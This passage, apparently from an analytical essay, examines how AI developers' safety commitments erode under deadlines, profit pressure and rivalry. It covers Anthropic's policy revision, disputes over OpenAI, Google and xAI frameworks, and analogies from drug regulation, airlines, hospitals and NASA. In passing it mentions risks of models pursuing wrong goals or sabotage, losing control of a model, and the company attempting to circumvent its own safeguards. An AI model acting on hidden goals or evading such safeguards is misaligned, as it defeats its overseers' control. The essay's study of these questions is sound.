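Some parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. It must also say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. According to Anthropic's log of revisions (2026), version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. These changes make it harder for the company to take risks without disclosing them, but they don't require it to delay a release.

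### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in an announcement published the same day. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event, which would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available.

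The company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and requirements that no company could meet alone. It gave the example of security against the most capable state attackers, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described this as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, a form of means–ends decoupling, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

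The company's remaining argument was that if one careful developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. This is reasonable if the rivals are close behind and a pause wouldn't change their behaviour. But it is hard to check, because it depends on what would have happened if the company had waited.

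### Pressure on the people who measure

Holden Karnofsky helped develop these policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic to work on its version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took significant responsibility for the change, which he had been pushing for since February 2025. One of his arguments is that the old promise was making Anthropic's risk assessments less reliable.

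If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own rules would have required a pause or slowdown, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

This could happen without anyone lying. Suppose the invented company would lose $100 million if it declared its model safe and was wrong. If declaring the model dangerous means adding a better filter for $5 million, that declaration saves money on average whenever the chance of danger is above 5 per cent. If it means a halt that costs $60 million, it saves money only when the chance is above 60 per cent. If an evaluator puts the chance at 30 per cent, declaring the model dangerous would save the company money in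 the first case and lose it money in the second, although her evidence is the same. In the second case, her managers might ask for another test, or decide that the threshold was always meant to be read more narrowly.

Anthropic's record fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had therefore acted cautiously under uncertainty, as its rules required, when it could introduce the safeguards at what it called reasonable cost.

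In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not meet another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Pressure could distort such judgements, but a positive finding would have required relatively little extra work. The main additional requirement was a written case about the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. There is therefore no public test of what Anthropic would have done if a positive finding had meant stopping.

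Karnofsky's remedy was to reduce the consequences of a finding for the company. An evaluator can more easily give an honest report of a 30 per cent chance of danger if it doesn't trigger a halt, but the company can then launch the model despite the report. Karnofsky accepted that the flexibility to do the right thing is also the "flexibility to do nothing", and that the new policy doesn't ensure that the reports or the safety goals are good.

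How much it means to meet a goal depends on the goal's wording. One of Anthropic's first goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Launching them was enough to meet it, and Anthropic had done so by April 2026. It then set more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Another of the first goals was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounty's results. Meeting this goal means more because the company could have tried and failed, but Anthropic set and graded both goals itself.

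Karnofsky's argument also supports a different remedy. If the problem is that a company judges its own models under a rule that could seriously harm it, the rule could stay strict and someone else could do the judging. Karnofsky favoured outside review but considered it experimental and risky, because an unreasonable reviewer could damage the company, which would struggle to respond publicly without revealing confidential details. Anthropic would also need reviewers without close ties to its staff, many of whom belong to the same small community as the qualified reviewers.

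### What the old promise achieved

The promise had helped safety work compete for attention. Making a model hard to misuse takes work from many departments with different managers and priorities. Staff have to build filters into the product, answer customers who complain that the filters block harmless requests, and ensure that partners who sell the model run the same filters. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have achieved this without a public goal and an officer whose job was to pursue it across the company. Staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard also had to consider that they would need to explain the change in the next published report.

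He found the effect on security more mixed. The policy led to a large effort to stop anyone copying the weights out of the company, but he worried that this had drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. This is another example of the multitask problem, but here a measurable safety task may have crowded out other safety tasks.

Work on the next level of safeguards had no such urgency. The targets looked so hard to reach that staff could either gamble on unlikely projects or make gradual improvements and hope that models wouldn't reach the threshold soon. Karnofsky concluded that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, as a runner may do better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. That is plausible as advice on motivation, but a threshold is meant to mark when a model becomes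 dangerous enough to need certain safeguards, and it needs them even if the company finds them hard to build.

### Did Anthropic displace its goal?

Anthropic's case looks like displacement by the test used so far. Anthropic had stated the goal publicly and expected it to conflict with its plans to develop and release models. It had learned that thresholds were hard to measure, that governments were slow and that the safeguards were hard to build, but it did not claim to have learned that future models would be less dangerous or that weaker safeguards would contain them.

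Version 2.2 already had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent protection. Using that exception wouldn't have displaced the goal, because the goal had depended on rivals from the start. But version 3.0 states that the situation in which others race ahead of a developer that has paused "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic removed the promise before the exception applied. Karnofsky thought that waiting until the last moment would have sent other developers a worse signal, that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

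Nobody has identified a specific model that the old rules would have delayed. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected a conflict, which was more honest than breaking the promise later but just as much a retreat.

Critics thought Anthropic had misled people about how firm the promise was. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Another comment was that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied to similar criticism in his post that the revision had taken a year of hard work. He agreed that the policy had seemed like a firm promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter pointed out that he stood to become very rich through his wife if the company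 went public, which is a reason to judge his argument on its merits rather than on his authority.

Some people had predicted the outcome. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another LessWrong post, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saying he had been right to call the policy empty, then asks where he had said so beforehand. A comment in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written while OpenAI's framework was still in beta, had already argued that Anthropic's policy didn't strictly require a pause and that the company probably wouldn't pause until its safeguards were sufficient.

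GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better on balance for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. GovAI's main worry was that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding similar reports.

### A pause without a pledge

Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any leading developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks to improve security and move technical staff to safety projects.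 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger.

The pause weakens the claim that a company will never accept a delay that its rules don't require. But it doesn't show that the policy worked, because no threshold triggered the pause, and Anthropic chose its start date and length. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing in November, but no one can tell from its policy whether it will be willing next time.

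It is also unclear how much the pause hurt Anthropic. Amodei mentioned "costly delays", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Anthropic had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier, and investors might have been expected to punish a slower schedule. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

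### Relaxing the rules because of a rival

The main text of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

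These conditions would prevent a quiet or casual adjustment, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause is narrower in one respect than the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2, because it requires a rival to have released the system, not just be close to building it. Even so, if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could allow all the others to loosen their rules. Each might stay a little safer than the careless developer, but the public would still face several weaker sets of safeguards instead of one.

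A company can also avoid a requirement by disputing what it means. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for.

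Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguard depends on a capability nobody can measure well. The company can't show that the model has crossed the threshold, so the safeguard may never apply unless those who want to launch have to show that the model is below it.

### Late documents and a missed limit

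Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later and added more detail at the end of April. Google argued that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where developers promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

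The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. The Seoul text didn't set a deadline for publishing test results, so Google could argue that it had broken no rule. But members of the public were already using the model and could have come to harm whether or not the company called it experimental. Because the card was late, outsiders couldn't examine the results before or at the launch, when they would have been most useful, though the delay doesn't show that Google skipped any tests.

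A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated a version of Gemini 3 called Deep Think. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said that Google had carried out additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Based on the timing and the scores, Gallagher suspects that the Deep Think update was already running on this new model.

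xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a rule that was much easier to check. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9 per cent, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. That may be a coincidence, or xAI may have worked on the model until it was just under the limit. If it did, the rule changed the product, though probably by no more than the number required.

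### Scoring the promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights and report their models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score each company on public evidence that it had kept the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average score for securing model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

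These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero, while one that described mediocre security in detail would earn points. OpenAI's high score is compatible with its safety staff's trouble getting computing power, because the promise to provide that computing power wasn't among the eight scored. The method suits promises to publish something, but a company can publish test results without having delayed a launch because of them.

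*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of the frameworks that companies wrote after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and almost none of the companies specified which capabilities would make them pause development. These scores cover only the text of the frameworks, so a company could score highly for a strict framework that it ignored. As Gallagher notes, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited.

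To find out whether written commitments hold when they would delay a release, researchers would need a list of cases in which a framework required a delay, including those that never became public. Most of those records are available only inside the companies.

### What outsiders can detect

Outsiders can detect an open revision most easily, because the company publishes the old and new texts and explains the difference. They may still not know why the company made the change when it did. In May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed them to exclude thefts by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with authorised access to the weights. In the changelog, it justified the revision by saying that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on such thefts. Karnofsky later gave a reason that wasn't in the changelog, which was that protecting against these employees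 would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but the second describes a safeguard that gave way to a schedule.

Readers can find an unannounced change to a safety framework only by comparing it with the earlier version. When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, Adler noticed that it no longer required safety tests of some customised versions of the company's models, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. Groups such as the Midas Project now track these documents, so a company can't assume that such changes will go unnoticed. However, these groups can compare only what companies publish, and a manager can tell staff to interpret a rule more loosely without changing its wording.

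Non-compliance is the hardest to see unless the rule concerns something public, such as a model card or a test score. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days late, had left basic techniques out of others, and had not designed one set to show the safety margin its policy required. It judged that these lapses had posed little risk. The company then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Outsiders would probably never have learned about the missing techniques if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them.

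The distorted judgement that worried Karnofsky may leave no trace, because the company has followed its procedure and the report is complete. His Risk Reports could help if they include enough detail for an independent expert to disagree with them. But version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

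## Under what conditions does displacement become more likely?

AI developers have launched too few comparable models, and disclosed too little about each, for anyone to work out statistically when their safety goals are displaced. Researchers have better data on drug regulators, airlines, schools and hospitals, which make hundreds of similar decisions and leave records of the results. None of their studies included an AI company, so any conclusion about AI developers drawn from them is an inference.

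### Deadlines

In 1992 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Drug companies paid fees that let the agency hire more staff, and in return it had to review nine out of ten applications on time. It had six months for drugs that offered a significant improvement and 12 months, later cut to 10, for most others. If it fell behind, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

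*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The researchers counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning. They initially reported rates of 14 per cent for near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent for the others.

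The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Daniel Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency had missed "a whole bunch" too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates were 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others. This made the near-deadline rate three times as high, instead of nearly five times. A few missed warnings changed the ratio so much because the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other.

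Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) re-examined the question using a larger set of drugs in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, and found that the deadlines had clearly changed the timing of FDA decisions. If a priority drug was still under review, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve it in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. There was no such peak before 1992.

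They then looked at what later happened to 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. If 5 per cent of the other drugs received such a warning, about 15 per cent of the near-deadline drugs would. The comparison adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. Carpenter and his colleagues suspected the damage happened late in the review, when officials should have been settling the drug's label and planning how to manage its risks.

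Their explanation resembles the multitask model. Congress can see immediately that the FDA has missed a deadline, but a poor approval may not become apparent for years, if ever.

The main objection is that a drug may reach its deadline because it is hard to judge, and hard cases may cause more trouble no matter when the FDA approves them. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 study left out obvious factors of this kind and contained clear errors. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Like Carpenter, they were defending a position, since two of them had written the FDA's reply to the 2008 study.

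Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, addressed part of this objection by studying dates unrelated to any particular drug. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued almost 19 per cent of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months, although no official deadline fell then. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere didn't. Approvals in Asia rose before the Lunar New Year. Difficult applications seem unlikely to come due just before a national holiday, so the pattern looks more like officials trying to finish pending work.

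In the US and the EU, drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The excess was larger in years when regulators left more approvals until December. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were more novel or that companies had timed their applications to get an easier review. They suggest officials rushed to approve drugs rather than reject them because people praise an agency for its approvals but can't see the harm that its rejections prevent.

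This evidence has weaknesses too. A report of an adverse effect doesn't prove that the drug caused it. Popular drugs also attract more reports, though the result held when the study adjusted for popularity in the US. With the fullest set of controls, the US result for December narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, while the European result was well within it. The study also couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are usually too cautious, a rushed review might do more good than harm.

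The drug studies suggest that a launch date can weaken a safety check even if nobody's pay depends on meeting it, because regulators rushed to meet dates they faced no penalty for missing. The Washington Post's report that OpenAI's staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before a fixed launch date fits this pattern. The comparison with drug regulators could understate or overstate the effect. A developer, unlike the FDA, earns money from the product it is checking, so the pressure to meet the date may be stronger. But a developer can change a model the week after launch, so a hurried check may do less harm.

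### Money and survival

One might expect a company that is short of money to cut safety first. Gaba and Greve write in INSEAD Knowledge that an airline has to ask "how safe can we afford to be?" Their paper *Safe or Profitable?* (2019) tested how airlines balance safety and profit by looking at changes to their fleets. Replacing an aircraft model that has a poor safety record is expensive, so the two goals clearly conflict, at least in the short term.

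Gaba and Greve compared how airlines with low and high profits responded to accidents. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* reports that the less profitable airlines changed their fleets more and sold models that people saw as less safe. Gaba and Greve argue that managers who are missing both their safety and profit goals begin to worry about the company's survival, and give priority to whichever goal they think matters more for it. A profitable airline can expect to recover from losing passengers after another crash, but a struggling one may not survive.

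However, a change of fleet is an imperfect measure of safety. If an airline sells a suspect aircraft and another airline flies it, passengers as a whole are no safer. Struggling airlines may also sell aircraft to raise cash. And an airline could replace its most notorious model while spending less on maintenance that passengers can't see.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied accidents at all large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Dawn's (2015) summary, accidents were most frequent when airlines were hitting their profitability targets, and less frequent when they were well below or well above them. Madsen suggested that managers close to a target may pay less attention to safety without realising it. An airline far below its target can't reach it by saving a little on safety, and one far above doesn't need to. But accidents at large US airlines are so rare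 that a few more or fewer could change the pattern, and the study couldn't observe managers' attention.

Taken together, the two studies suggest that managers are most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would get them to a target, and least tempted when they think an accident could put the company out of business. Neither study supports the simpler idea that richer companies take better care of safety.

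If the same is true of AI, a developer close to a promised revenue figure before a stock market listing may be more likely to shorten a safety check than one with no hope of reaching it. Fear of losing customers may also protect the public less in AI than in aviation. Airline passengers bear the risk of a crash and can choose another airline, whereas most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would not be the developer's customers.

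### Targets that did harm and targets that didn't

Governments often judge public agencies by their output, such as the number of criminal cases solved, because it is hard to judge what the work achieves for society. In *Goal Displacement*, Bohte and Meier (2000) linked this practice to what they called organisational cheating. They studied Texas, where the state judged schools by standardised tests but let them exempt some pupils.

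Suppose that 70 of a school's 100 pupils would pass. If the school exempts 15 of those who would fail, its pass rate rises from 70 to 82 per cent, although nobody has learned anything more. Some exemptions are fair, for instance for a child who has only just started learning English, so researchers can treat a high number of them as a warning sign but not as proof that a school cheated.

The best-known counterexample comes from England's National Health Service, where from 2004 the government required hospitals to treat, admit or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for effort substitution, in which staff neglect whatever the target doesn't measure, and gaming, in which they make the measured result look better than it is. Waiting times improved dramatically across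 all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of any of the harms critics had predicted.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) reached a more mixed conclusion from records of hospital visits between 2011 and 2013. By then, a hospital that missed the four-hour target in a given week could be fined about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average patient. The number of patients leaving the emergency department spiked sharply just before the four-hour mark. The study estimated what the pattern would have been without the target and compared patient outcomes in the two situations.

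Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders to stop the clock, since the patients received little additional treatment. This looks like the gaming that Kelman and Friedman had not found in earlier years. Yet affected patients waited 19 minutes less and were 14 per cent less likely to die within 30 days. Deaths fell mostly where waits had shortened, and the fall didn't vary with how many extra patients doctors admitted, so the shorter waits were probably the cause.

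That estimate assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise similar to those who stayed longer. Gruber and colleagues checked this using the characteristics they could observe, but doctors may have noticed things that weren't recorded. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* also reports their caution that the results might not apply to other settings.

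At Stafford Hospital, which was under the same target, some patients went without food, water or help to reach the toilet. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis concluded in 2013 that the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, had put national waiting targets, its finances and its bid for the greater independence of foundation trust status ahead of acceptable care. The trust had cut staff to save money when its wards already had too few nurses.

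Stafford is consistent with the national studies, because an average over 155 trusts can improve while one of them fails badly. No one can tell from Stafford alone how much harm the waiting target did, since the trust was also trying to save money and win its new status, and other hospitals had the same target and didn't collapse.

### Why the results differ

The Texas and English targets differed most clearly in how closely each measure tracked its purpose. Emergency patients are often better off simply because they are seen sooner, so even a doctor who cared only about meeting the target would do some good. In the multitask model's terms, the English target rewarded work that overlapped with patient safety. Texas schools, by contrast, could raise their pass rates by exempting pupils, which did nothing for those pupils' education.

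Hospitals also needed enough staff to meet the target honestly, by treating people faster. A hospital with too few has to take staff from somewhere else or manipulate the figures. Having too few staff may be why Stafford did so badly, though we can't separate the effect of staffing from that of poor management in a single case.

Displacement is also more likely when nobody checks how staff reached their reported numbers. In the University of Kansas' *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees* (2017), Niki den Nieuwenboer describes a unit whose senior managers watched its performance figures but never checked that employees had done the work behind them. Middle managers got their subordinates to behave unethically so that they could report the right numbers. Many employees raised ethical concerns, but most went along, even if only to keep their jobs.

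Senior managers can make displacement more likely by taking part in it. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of test cheating in Georgia's elementary schools, found that explanations based on individual teachers couldn't account for large outbreaks, which tended to happen when decisions to break rules moved to more senior levels. Individual psychology still plays some part. Knowledge at Wharton describes research suggesting that people who miss a specific goal are more likely to misreport their results than people who were only asked to do their best.

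AI developers use both kinds of target. A target for how often a model refuses requests to help with an attack is close to the purpose of the check, provided that the test requests resemble what attackers would ask, unlike a target for completing every test by Friday. The hospital example suggests that a developer could safely put some pressure on its staff to meet the first target, but that pressure to meet the second would mainly get tests finished. Even the refusal rate could become misleading, as the Texas pass rate did, if the people judged by it can decide which requests to leave out.

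### Rivals

Managers at AI companies often say that they can't slow down because a competitor won't. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this argument mathematically. The model isn't evidence of how companies behave, but it shows which assumptions the argument needs.

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins safely when e is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

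If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses as much safety as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If its lead in capability is Δ, that level is

s = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ is larger than e. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and so could expect just under 0.3. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking, and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. The table shows what happens when the lead or the enmity changes.

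| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |

Extra teams can raise the risk because they tend to make the race closer. The average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five, if enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The risk is smaller when skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the leader is then usually further ahead.

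Information about capabilities also increases the risk. If the two teams in that example knew nothing about their capabilities, including their own, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk would be 50 per cent instead of 67. A leader that knows the race is close cuts its precautions to stay in front, and it would have less reason to cut them so far if it didn't know.

All of this depends on a single race that one team wins outright. In the model, safety work always slows a team down, and the teams can't make agreements and have no regulator. Real developers release new AI models every few months and share the market, and some of their safety work makes a product easier to sell. A company might also behave better than the model predicts because its staff would refuse to release something with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

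Anthropic's version 3.0 policy, which requires a delay only if the company has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards, is close to the model's prediction. But people at Anthropic may have used the same reasoning the model is based on without testing whether it is true. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, both made while facing strong competitors, show that rivalry doesn't determine every launch decision. A better test would compare how long developers spent on safety checks when a rival had just released a similar AI system and when none had. Researchers would also have to adjust for automated testing.

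### How far AI developers meet the conditions

Whether AI developers meet each condition is an inference from their conduct so far, and the answer may differ between companies and between launches.

| Condition that may make displacement more likely | Strength of the evidence | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date falls before the safety check is finished | Moderate. Several large drug studies found a link, but critics dispute the results for official deadlines | Sometimes. Anonymous sources described this at OpenAI |
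| Decisions pile up just before a date | Limited. One international drug study found more reported harm in busier Decembers | Unclear. Developers rarely publish how many checks their staff run at once |
| A profit or revenue target is just within reach | Limited. One study of US airlines found more accidents near profit targets | Plausible around stock market listings, but nobody has tested it |
| Managers don't expect an accident to threaten the company's survival | Limited. Airlines' fleet changes fit this explanation, but they measure safety indirectly | Probably for harms that fall mainly on people who aren't customers |
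| People can hit the target without serving its purpose, and nobody checks how they did it | Moderate. Studies of schools and a company unit support it, and the English waiting target shows that a well-chosen number can help | Often, when the target is to complete tests or publish a document |
| Staff must meet targets without enough people or money | Limited. Mid Staffordshire is a detailed case, but it had several problems at once | Sometimes. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly lacked computing power |
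| Close rivals are willing to take more risk | Theoretical. The racing model assumes much of what it would need to prove | Largely. Leading developers compete closely, and some of their policies allow weaker safeguards because of rivals |

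## What happens when a safety function answers to the people it checks?

The studies of deadlines, profits and targets didn't compare safety teams with different reporting lines. Accident investigators have looked at reporting lines more closely because they can question managers and read internal records. Their best-documented case is NASA, which lost two space shuttles 17 years apart. After each loss, an inquiry found that safety staff had depended on the managers whose work they checked.

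### The safety staff nobody invited

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints in the boosters. Managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues write that by that point the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

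The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reported later that year. After many hours of testimony, its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none was on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

The commission traced this partly to reporting lines. At Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Most safety offices at Kennedy Space Center, the launch site, reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for flight. The chief engineer at headquarters had overall responsibility for safety but only 20 staff. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's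 reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

An effective safety office might have noticed the danger long before the accident. On the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found only one O-ring problem in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to Challenger's last, the 25th, more than half the missions had one. Looking for such trends was the safety staff's job, but nobody did the analysis. Marshall's head of reliability later told the commission that the trend "just jumps off the page at you" once someone puts the data together.

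Reporting lines don't explain all of this. After NASA declared the shuttle operational in 1982, it let its safety workforce at Marshall shrink while the number of flights grew. Safety staff also made mistakes. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson Space Center, which managed the shuttle programme, proposed a change that ended the requirement for individual projects to report flight-safety problems to the programme's managers. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system. For more than three years after NASA reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup seal, problem reports still described it as having one. An independent office that made the same mistakes would have had little to say at the teleconference.

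NASA had also succeeded with a similar structure. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the agency's safety work had depended on the human spaceflight programme for funding since the early 1960s. Three astronauts died in a fire on the ground in 1967, but NASA then landed people on the Moon, and the Rogers Commission admired how thorough its procedures had been in those years. A safety team can apparently do good work under programme managers who want to hear from it and pay for enough staff, but the reporting line doesn't protect the team if those managers or their successors lose interest.

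Independent advisers didn't necessarily examine every hazard either. After the 1967 fire, Congress set up an outside panel of safety advisers, whose work ranged from the shuttle's tyres to its supply of spare parts. The commission found no sign that they had ever examined the design of the booster joints.

### A new office without the money

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office and hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to lead it. On the organisation chart, the safety function was now an independent team.

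The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that, in practice, Rodney's office could set policy but had no direct authority over safety work at the space centres, and that the programmes still paid for that work. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed this out in 1990 and recommended that NASA fund its safety staff centrally. NASA had still not done so 13 years later.

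By then, shuttle managers bought safety work from the centres, and their budget determined how much they could buy. If the invented company worked this way, the head of product could order a two-week check instead of a six-week one, without ever needing to overrule the risk team. The team would have to stay on good terms with her to get more work next year.

One manager at Johnson held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He ran the safety review before each launch for headquarters, but also advised the shuttle programme on safety. The board concluded that NASA expected him to independently assess his own work.

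### Columbia

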